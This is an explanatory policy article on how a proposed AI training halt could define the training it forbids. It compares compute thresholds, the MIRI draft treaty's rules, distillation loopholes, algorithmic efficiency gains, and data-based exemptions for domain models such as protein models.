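# How an AI training halt could separate general-purpose training from exempt domain work

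## What a training halt has to define

An AI training halt is an agreement to stop developers from training more capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Most proposals call for a treaty led by the United States and China. The main worry behind them is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system. No such treaty exists, but several have been drafted. Companies and universities also train models that forecast the weather, transcribe speech or steer cars, so every draft needs wording that distinguishes this work from the training that worries the drafters.

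A training halt needs wording that stops general-purpose training but allows exempt domain work, even when both use the same amount of computation. For example, two companies might each train a model using about 2 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps used to measure computation. One trains on protein sequences, and its model predicts the shape a new protein will fold into. The other trains on web pages and books, and its model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about proteins too.

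*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, assumes that some training runs should go ahead during a halt, such as those with small computing budgets or narrow, safe aims. Monitors would then have to verify that only approved work was running on the chips, which they cannot do until somebody has written down what counts as narrow and safe. That definition cannot be based on the type of software, because many protein models use the transformer, the same kind of neural network that underlies language models.

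### Compute, training runs and kinds of model

Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer spends on training a model. For most current networks a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate: six, times the number of parameters, times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the small units into which developers cut the data, such as fragments of words. The six comes from the arithmetic of learning. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four further operations while the training software works out how to change the parameters so that the next prediction is better. A language model with 70 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

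6 × (70 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

This formula gives the same total whether the tokens represent word fragments or amino acids, as long as its two inputs are the same. It is also only approximate. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only that fraction should be counted. The formula also leaves out the computation used to have a model generate practice answers for itself, which has become a large part of some training.

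*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that of gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, at about 5 × 10^24. The largest runs have since used far more. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. The two runs in the example are therefore large for a university but small for a leading AI company.

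A training run is any process that adjusts a model's parameters by learning. Developers usually start with pre-training, the large first run that forms the model, followed by post-training, which includes everything that later adapts or strengthens it. Post-training includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller, more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for good answers. A halt has to define which of these it covers. If it covered only pre-training, every company could keep strengthening the models it already had.

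A halt also has to define a general-purpose model, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, and a domain model, which serves one field or task. The two models in the example are easy to classify. A general language model that a hospital fine-tunes to summarise patients' notes is harder, because the product serves one domain but probably keeps most of the model's general abilities. The language model in the example can also do some work on proteins, although the protein model cannot draft a contract. An exemption for "protein research", read literally, would therefore cover a general-purpose model that a company applied to proteins.

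### Four tests and two ways to fail

Proposals for separating general-purpose training from exempt domain work use four kinds of test. A compute test forbids any run above a fixed number of FLOP. A data test depends on the training data, so it treats a run on protein sequences differently from a run on general text. A capability test forbids models that can do too much. A purpose test permits or forbids a run based on its intended use, and in practice starts with the developer's own declaration.

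These rules require different kinds of evidence, which become available at different times. A developer can estimate compute and list the data before training starts. Nobody can test capability until there is a model to examine, and by then much of the training has happened. The developer has a purpose from the start, but an inspector cannot measure it and has to infer it from documents, behaviour and the other three kinds of evidence.

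Any of the tests can forbid harmless training (over-inclusion) or permit training that the halt was supposed to prevent (under-inclusion). Over-inclusion would stop the protein company, although its model brings nobody closer to superintelligence. Under-inclusion would let the language-model company carry on by adding protein data to its web pages and calling the run biology. The two errors are not equally harmful. Scher and colleagues, who regard the creation of superintelligence under present conditions as a threat to human survival, want a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They also list the loss of beneficial AI among the drawbacks of their plan, and anyone who thinks the danger is smaller will give that loss more weight.

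Whether the protein model is harmless depends on what the halt is for, which drafts tend to pass over. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that governments might sign for different reasons: AI systems beyond human control, military instability, engineered pandemics, or unemployment. A government that cared most about pandemics might well want the protein model stopped and see little reason to stop a contract-drafting one. The main drafts are aimed at superintelligence, and for that purpose the protein model counts as harmless. But two signatories could agree on a treaty's wording and still disagree about which of its results were mistakes.

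### How the wording changed, 2023 to 2026

The open letter that made a pause a public issue barely defined what would be paused. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model, and the laboratories knew well enough what the signatories meant, but inspectors could not have used the phrase as a rule. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, and the letter gave no other measure. It was unclear, for example, whether a model that predicted protein folding superbly but could not write a sentence would count as more powerful than GPT-4. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early plan for a pause that would begin when tests found a dangerous capability, noted that calls for a moratorium had not been tied to any such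 tests.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) drafts a treaty under which states would ban AI systems whose development took more than a set amount of compute, initially 10^24 FLOP. It describes this threshold as a "proxy for the model's capabilities". The parties would meet every year to revise it, because better algorithms would make dangerous systems possible with less compute.

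The same draft also bans artificial general intelligence outright, defining it as AI that reaches human level at a wide variety of intellectual tasks without being confined to a narrow domain. The protein model would fall outside that definition but still exceed the numerical limit. Because a run has to satisfy both provisions, the protein company would have to stop work along with its neighbour. Miotti mentioned other criteria, including benchmark scores, the domains in which a system applies and the presence of dangerous capabilities, but left them to national laws that states could add on top of the treaty. A state could use these criteria to forbid more, but not to exempt the protein company.

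Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt. It keeps the FLOP count and adds a system of supervision. Training above a strict threshold, again 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal. Training between that and a lower threshold would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Authorities would locate the world's AI chips and check how their owners used them. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms because, as Finke explains, a limit on compute does not by itself pause AI. Better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under the limit.

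The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI, including old protein models. Training a new protein model as large as the one in the example would be illegal for its size alone. Only a carve-out, a provision that permits a named kind of training that the general rule would forbid, could allow it.

Two proposals from 2026 again changed which training a halt would cover. Under Plan A, proposed that summer by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the plan as allowing training during the pause only in audited clusters of chips. A level of capability thus determines when the pause begins, and enforcement relies largely on a list of approved clusters. The auditors would still have to decide what may run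 in them.

Under the "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would make only chips suited to inference, which is the running of a finished model. Older chips would gradually go out of service. Philosopher Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, described the pause to Nautilus as a stop of perhaps ten years. The proposal firmly separates training from inference but doesn't distinguish between kinds of training, so the protein company would run short of suitable chips just as its neighbour would. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers devote one sentence to a remedy, "scientific preserves" under international control where declared research could still use training-capable chips.

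Over these three and a half years, the wording became easier to check but moved further from the capabilities people feared. "More powerful than GPT-4" referred to capability but specified nothing an inspector could count. Inspectors can estimate FLOP, and they can probably recognise a type of chip even more easily. This may be a sensible compromise between rivals who do not trust each other, but neither a FLOP total nor a type of chip distinguishes training on protein data from training on text. Exceptions, rather than the main rule, now have to spare domain work, and applying them requires somebody to judge what a run is really for.

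### Pacing, and where governments stand

Much of the talk of slowing down in the second half of 2026 was about pacing rather than a halt. Pacing means that developers keep training more capable models, but more slowly or under conditions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a public letter on the subject in July. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for training to stop.

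In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed going further, though still short of a halt. The law firm Holland & Knight sets out his three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with other governments. The second step could use capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain rate would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer developed it further. Companies might also limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Competitors that agree to hold back development risk breaking US antitrust law, so such a deal probably needs the government's help.

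Pacing by checkpoint does not need a list of forbidden runs, since the developer may proceed once the model passes. Such a list is harder to avoid when pacing by compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that many schemes cut the compute that companies devote to frontier models, and suggests that companies use the freed compute to serve existing models or study safety. A company might prefer to train a protein model with it, and someone would then have to decide whether that was really frontier development.

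Governments have not yet committed to pacing or a halt. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Officials met the signatories again on December 3. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026), the meeting set deadlines that require an external auditor by the end of December and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The deadlines do not limit what a company may train.

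The talks between Washington and Beijing have a similar scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At their summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also said there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December. A treaty capping compute looks a long way off,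 though Holliday thinks a run of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks could quickly change what policymakers regard as reasonable.

The nearest thing to a definition in Washington is the statutory definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. An executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has exactly the same meaning for now, so in federal usage the protein model is Super Intelligence too. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition. Only Congress can put one into law, and the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public.

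As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a definition of the training that a halt would forbid. The European Union has come closest, with a law in force that defines general-purpose models by a mixture of tests. That law places duties on the companies that make such models but lets them continue training.

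## Drawing the line by training compute

Halt proposals rely on training compute more than on any other test. A compute limit treats a company training a protein model and one training a language model alike, wherever the treaty sets the threshold. Supporters know this but still prefer the rule because an inspector can apply it early and without interpreting anything.

### Why count compute?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that compute can be estimated before training starts, while a capability test requires a model to test. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which explains the numbers in the institute's draft treaty, argues that such a test may come too late, because people may be unable to contain a dangerous AI once it exists. Advance estimates also make accidental violations less likely, because a company knows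 weeks beforehand that a run will pass 10^24 FLOP but could pass a capability limit without noticing.

Counting compute also means inspectors don't have to decide what a model is for, or whether a dataset is really about biology. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control treaties often use numerical caps to avoid disputes about wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

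*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers can only look for dangerous abilities they have thought of. A limit on compute restricts the scale of training itself, so it also offers some protection against abilities that nobody anticipated.

Finally, large amounts of compute require scarce hardware. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares compute to enriched uranium, which is also expensive and hard to produce. AI chips come from a few factories, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it across a border. According to MIRI's *Summary*, NVIDIA designs most of the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A run's FLOP total depends on how many chips the developer uses and for how long, so a government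 that knows where the chips are can use that information to check the total a developer claims.

None of these supporters thinks compute itself is the danger. Scher and colleagues write: "We would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system." They explain that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training, and that "Computational resources are an available proxy." Developers can use small experiments to forecast how well a larger model will predict text. MIRI notes that such forecasts don't show at what point a model could do AI research by itself, and that they assume fixed algorithms and data, both of which keep improving.

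### What the MIRI draft counts and forbids

The draft sets its monitored threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the strict one. Before starting a run between the two thresholds, a developer must submit the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. US and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body may then ask for saved copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

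The draft treaty sets a separate limit for models that already exist, which nobody may post-train with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can try to stop people from greatly strengthening them. The draft therefore treats all further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, whatever the developer calls it.

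This leaves plenty of room for modest domain work. Suppose the hospital mentioned earlier fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of patients' notes. It would use

6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

less than a twentieth of the monitored threshold. The hospital would not even have to report the run.

The draft defines a training run broadly, to include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model improves by competing against itself) and large searches over training settings that also update the parameters. With a narrower definition, a company could avoid the ban by giving its training another name. However, the definitions do not specify whether several post-training runs on the same model add up. A company might do ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each below the limit. It would have to report every run, so inspectors could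 see the pattern and refuse approval, but the definitions should still make clear whether such runs count together.

The word "operation" also needs defining, because computers can store numbers at different levels of precision, such as 32, 16 or 8 bits. Lower precision makes the arithmetic faster, and AI training can often tolerate the rounding errors. NVIDIA's H100, the chip the draft uses as its unit, performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and about twice as many 8-bit ones.

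The draft counts each run's operations in two ways and uses the higher total. One count converts them into equivalent 16-bit operations, and the other adds them up in whatever format the developer used. The draft does not spell out the conversion, but it measures chip capacity by multiplying operations by the number of bits. If the same method applies here, a 32-bit operation counts as two, so a run of 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit format would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and break the ban. An 8-bit operation would convert to half an operation, but the second count treats it as a full one, so a developer could not get under the limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no conversion, which leaves open how to count the lower-precision operations that developers now use for much of their training.

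The draft also requires owners to declare any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The choice of 16 follows from the two thresholds. At peak speed, 16 chips perform

16 × (989 × 10^12) = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Dividing 10^22 by this speed gives about 630,000 seconds, or just over 7 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about 2 years. Chips rarely run at peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, the same cluster needs about 18 days to reach 10^22 and 5 years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues also get a week and two years, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which together give the same speed. The owner of an undeclared cluster could reach the monitored threshold within weeks, but reaching the banned level would be impractical.

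At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and 100,000 in about seven hours. A leading AI company would exceed the limit on the first day of an ordinary training run.

### Why strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several proposals. One of them, the 2025 plan *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and others, sets a limit a thousand times higher than Miotti's earlier treaty draft did. The table below shows both limits.

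| Proposal | Upper limit (FLOP) | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Rules on computing speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty draft | 10^24 | 10^21: regulation | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training existing models | 10^22: approval and monitoring | Declare clusters above 1.58 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None fixed |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 | 10^25: licence | Licence above 10^17; ban above 10^19 |
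| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25: reporting | Report above 10^18; ban above 10^20 |

The 10^25 limit in the entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than it looks. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, now lists it as a strict limit, but the earlier paper gives it as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

MIRI estimates that a training run at 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run at 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion. A limit at 10^24 would forbid a project that many universities could afford, while a limit at 10^27 would affect only a handful of companies.

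The proposed compute thresholds differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Aguirre wants a hard backstop against superintelligence and relies on other rules for less extreme systems. Keep the Future Human proposes licences that depend on capability, and the heaviest legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. Developers of narrow systems such as self-driving cars would face lighter rules. Aguirre admits that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent disruptive general AI unless the cap is quite low. The protein company's run would still be well under his cap, at one five-hundredth of the permitted compute.

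MIRI wants a much lower limit because it wants to keep new models less capable than today's best. It doesn't claim that today's best models are already dangerous in the relevant sense. It compares going further, without knowing how far is safe, to driving through fog towards a cliff. The low limit also provides a buffer against better algorithms, which will let a training run of the same size produce a more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect.

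MIRI also counts compute differently from Aguirre. Its limit applies to the FLOP in a training run, while his cap covers all the compute that goes into a model's output, including preparing the model's data and producing the answer. His 10^27 cap is therefore somewhat stricter than the same number would be under MIRI's rule, but far less than a thousand times stricter.

Crossing a compute threshold could trigger an audit instead of a ban. The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a treaty that would require audits for development above a compute threshold and let a network of AI safety institutes pause that development if they judged the risks unacceptable. A company training a protein model above the threshold would have to pay for an audit but could probably continue. This makes a crude threshold easier to defend, but it leaves the hard decision to auditors, who might be examining models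 that already exist.

### Same compute, different content

Compute is a reasonable guide to capability only among models that learn from similar material. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a language model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as developers add compute and data. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks such as programming. A protein model may improve with scale too, but its loss measures errors in predicting amino acids. Ten times the compute might make its predictions much better and still leave it unable to draft a contract.

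The MIRI draft does not account for this difference. Development that exceeds its limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." A protein laboratory that trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP without permission would be assumed to have that aim, whatever its model could do.

Supporters reply that a rule about content would be easier to evade. Adding protein data to a general run might disguise its subject, but it would not reduce the FLOP it used. Scher and colleagues similarly say that a narrow definition of AI would be easier to write if the technology were never going to change, but that a treaty covering only today's methods might encourage researchers to invent others outside it. Their draft lets the technical body grant carve-outs for harmless projects that exceed the limit.

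This is a good defence of compute as a barrier to cheating, but it doesn't mean the protein company's run is dangerous. Anyone who accepts the defence is accepting the loss of some protein research as worthwhile, and how much is lost depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 10^27 would block almost none for now. At 10^24 some research would already be lost, because some biological models have used more compute than that.

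The drawbacks of a compute threshold will also grow as chips become cheaper and more laboratories can afford large runs. Aguirre, who supports compute limits, concedes in *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?* that compute rules "won't work forever". As costs fall and hardware improves, he expects it to be hard to use them to distinguish work on "Tool AI", his term for AI that remains a tool for people, from work that might lead to general intelligence. An exemption for domain work would depend on the same distinction.

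### Capability that the count misses

A compute limit can also let through training that the halt was meant to stop. The relationship between compute and capability is best understood for pre-training, but developers have other ways to improve a model. They can post-train it to solve problems step by step, give it more computation each time it answers a question (inference-time computation), or use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher".

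Caputo argued in January 2025 that such methods threatened to undermine laws built around pre-training. He cited reports that several leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, perhaps because good training data was running short. Runs have since grown much larger, so pre-training had not reached its end. His warning about other sources of capability has held up better, and MIRI accepts that the effects of post-training and inference-time computation remain highly uncertain.

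Post-training is the easiest of these to cover. The MIRI draft counts it as training and sets a limit for existing models of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. That may still be too high, because a small amount of well-chosen post-training might add more ability than a much larger amount of pre-training, and nobody has a reliable formula for converting between the two.

The draft doesn't count computation used at inference, because a model that computes for longer before answering doesn't change its parameters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than controls on training. They therefore propose halting early, before anyone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running. Aguirre proposes a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for a running system, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. That would slow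 an extremely powerful system but would not affect an ordinary model that runs for an hour on a hard question.

Distillation is harder to count. Suppose a company trains a student with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by gpt-oss-120B. The student's training needs

6 × (10 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under the MIRI draft, this run would need approval but would be far below the threshold for the ban. Yet the student model also benefits from its teacher's training, which used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

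Keep the Future Human addresses this with a definition that counts all the computations that could have affected a model's output, including those that produced the training data. If another AI wrote that data, its training counts too, and so on back to a point where a human made a significant change. The student's total would then exceed 5 × 10^24. This closes the loophole in principle, but it requires knowing where the data came from. Web pages now contain a great deal of AI-written text, mostly unlabelled, so a developer who collected it could not calculate a total with much confidence, and the count would lose some of the simplicity that makes it appealing.

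The MIRI draft has another way to stop distillation. Any run above the monitored threshold may use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft counts methods of generating data as techniques. The technical body could therefore leave distillation off the list. To do so, it would have to judge methods by what they do as well as count FLOP.

### How better algorithms wear down a fixed number

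Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute language models need to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year on average. If that trend continues, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 in two years. A treaty that permitted 10^24 FLOP runs would then permit a much more capable model than it does today, even though its limit had not changed.

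If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP will do what a run of *g*² × 10^24 FLOP would do today. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to divide the limit by *g*².

The size of *g* is crucial. MIRI says that more recent data suggest a much faster trend than threefold, but gives no figure. The table below compares the threefold estimate with assumed rates of 6, 16 and 60, chosen for illustration. The rate can vary widely depending on what "efficiency" means. A narrow measure would count only better pre-training algorithms, while a broader one that compared finished models by their test scores would also count gains from better data, post-training and distillation.

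| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10^24 run would be worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Limit needed to hold capability steady | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | About 200 days |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 51 days |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^21 | About 7 days |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 | About 12 hours |

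The arithmetic assumes that improvements help equally at every scale, which may not be true. Even so, the rates lead to very different treaties. At threefold a year, the parties would have to cut the strict threshold to about a ninth of its original level after two years, which is awkward but manageable. At sixteenfold, a run small enough to escape all monitoring under the MIRI draft would by then match what 10^24 FLOP achieves now. At sixtyfold, a run at MIRI's strict threshold would achieve more than Aguirre's much higher cap allows today.

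Some of this erosion would happen before a treaty began. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it explained the thresholds, so negotiators who copied the number from the draft would be agreeing to a weaker limit than its drafters intended.

One remedy is to lower the limit regularly, as Miotti intends with yearly reviews. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, so the old threshold would return if they disagreed.

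The officials would also need evidence for a new limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest convening experts and running a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, the experts would lower the limit accordingly. A run's legality would still depend on its compute, but the tests would determine the limit. Errors in the tests could therefore make the limit too high or too low, and the paper recommends a large safety margin.

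A lower limit is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a facility with about 10,000 H100s is usually visible from space if nobody tries to hide it, mainly because of its cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and looks unremarkable from outside. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would take nearly ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the parties lowered the limit to 1.1 × 10^23, it could reach the limit in about a month.

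Each reduction in the compute limit makes smaller training runs illegal for domain developers too. A protein model that was permitted last year could exceed the limit this year because language models had improved, even if nothing had changed in protein research. The more often officials lower the limit to control general AI, the more the treaty depends on exemptions to protect other work.

The MIRI draft's other remedy is to slow the improvement itself by restricting research that makes general-purpose training significantly more powerful or greatly reduces the compute it needs. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips and into methods of spreading training across scattered facilities that inspectors might miss. Officials would either prohibit restricted research or classify it as controlled, which would let researchers continue under supervision.

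The draft's whitelist of approved techniques supports these restrictions. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors check that the code uses only listed methods. A new method in the code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Investigators would also rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research.

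The list does not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, where researchers could still test ideas in secret. MIRI describes its numbers as a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to create superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that 10^22 is not enough even with methods developed illegally later. A sudden discovery could prove either assumption wrong. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

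These research rules require the judgement that the compute count was supposed to avoid. The draft restricts research that improves general-purpose training, but permits and encourages "application-specific" work in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling, provided it does not advance general abilities. Somebody has to decide which category a project belongs to, often before its results are known. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they presented it mainly as a better method for machine translation. An official applying the draft's wording could reasonably have approved it as work on one narrow application.

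## Drawing the line by training data

A data test would let some runs exceed the general limit based on the data they train on. An inspector can usually tell protein sequences from web pages by opening the data files. The protein company in the example could finish its run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP because its model trains only on proteins, while the language-model company would have to stop.

### Why data is a good guide to breadth

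Training adjusts a model until it predicts its data well, and what the model has to learn depends on that data. Web pages contain recipes, court rulings, football results and software, so a model that predicts web pages well has learned something about all of these subjects, while a model that predicts amino acids has learned a good deal about proteins but nothing about the other subjects.

Inspectors can examine data, like compute, before training starts, and Scher and colleagues would let treaty staff refuse a monitored run if the developer withheld too much of its data. However, their limits are the same whatever the data contains. They suggest exemptions for activities, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, rather than for kinds of data.

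Some of the clearest evidence that data shapes ability comes from biology. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) discuss two models whose developers left out virus data. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests without viral proteins in its training data. Evo 2, which learns from genomes, did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. When some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, it became better at predicting viral sequences held out of the fine-tuning data.

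Leaving data out doesn't always work well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, reports that testers could still draw out some of the ability that ESM3's developers had tried to exclude. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that their approach assumes a close link between what the data contains and what the model can do. If models learn to generalise well from limited kinds of data, the approach will need revision.

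These failures involve closely related material. Viral proteins are still proteins, so a model trained on other proteins can infer something about them, but contract law has much less in common with proteins. A data test therefore looks fairly safe for protein sequences and weather records. It is weaker for material such as code and mathematics, which might strengthen general abilities even in a model built for one job.

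### The American precedent

The United States has already combined a compute threshold with a data test. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to collect reports on powerful AI models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained on "primarily biological sequence data". They had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but they did not need permission to train.

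The order set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, whereas a halt would use training data to grant exemptions. Under the order, the protein company in the example would have had to report its run, which used twenty times the biological threshold. The language-model company used the same amount of compute but would not have had to report its run, because that amount was only a fiftieth of the general threshold.

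The order's lower compute threshold for biological data was reasonable for a government worried about biological weapons, and it shows that a rule can set different compute limits for different data. But it provides little evidence about whether such a rule would withstand cheating in a halt, because companies had a reason to make biological data look general under the order, while a halt with a protein exemption would give them a reason to make general data look biological.

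The order did not define "primarily". Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* points out that, if the word means a majority, a developer could train on a huge amount of biological data and still avoid the lower threshold. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, so it could train on all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in the main public databases and most of its data would still be text.

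If those sequences average 200 amino acids and each amino acid is one token, they come to roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the data. Their share of the compute would be about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, fourteen times the amount that triggered reporting for a purely biological model. Epoch AI notes that such a mixed model might match or beat the smaller biological models that did have to be reported.

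Only one model in Epoch AI's survey, xTrimoPGLM-100B, clearly exceeded the biological line. This Chinese protein model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the line. Training compute for the largest biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the largest model would exceed MIRI's strict threshold within another year.

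*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes wording that avoids "primarily". The rule would first cover models trained with very large compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on "very large quantities" of biological data. It would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data. A developer could not escape the rule by adding text, because that would not reduce the quantity of biological data. But Epoch AI's mixed model, at 10^25 FLOP, would fall below the 10^26 threshold, so officials would have to show that its data was especially sensitive.

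President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. A later Trump order asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The United States tightened its biosecurity rules in August 2026, but the earlier AI restrictions still had no full replacement, according to Darth Sahara's *США усиливают биобезопасность из-за риска применения ИИ для создания патогенов* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

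### Newer proposals restrict the data itself

Recent proposals on biological data focus on who can obtain it. Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 includes the sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The higher levels cover measurements of what viruses do, up to data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily or cause worse disease.

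For the most sensitive levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure facility instead of downloading the data. They could not take away the parameters of any model trained there on highly hazardous data. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can recall data that is already public. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed this kind of framework in the journal Science in February.

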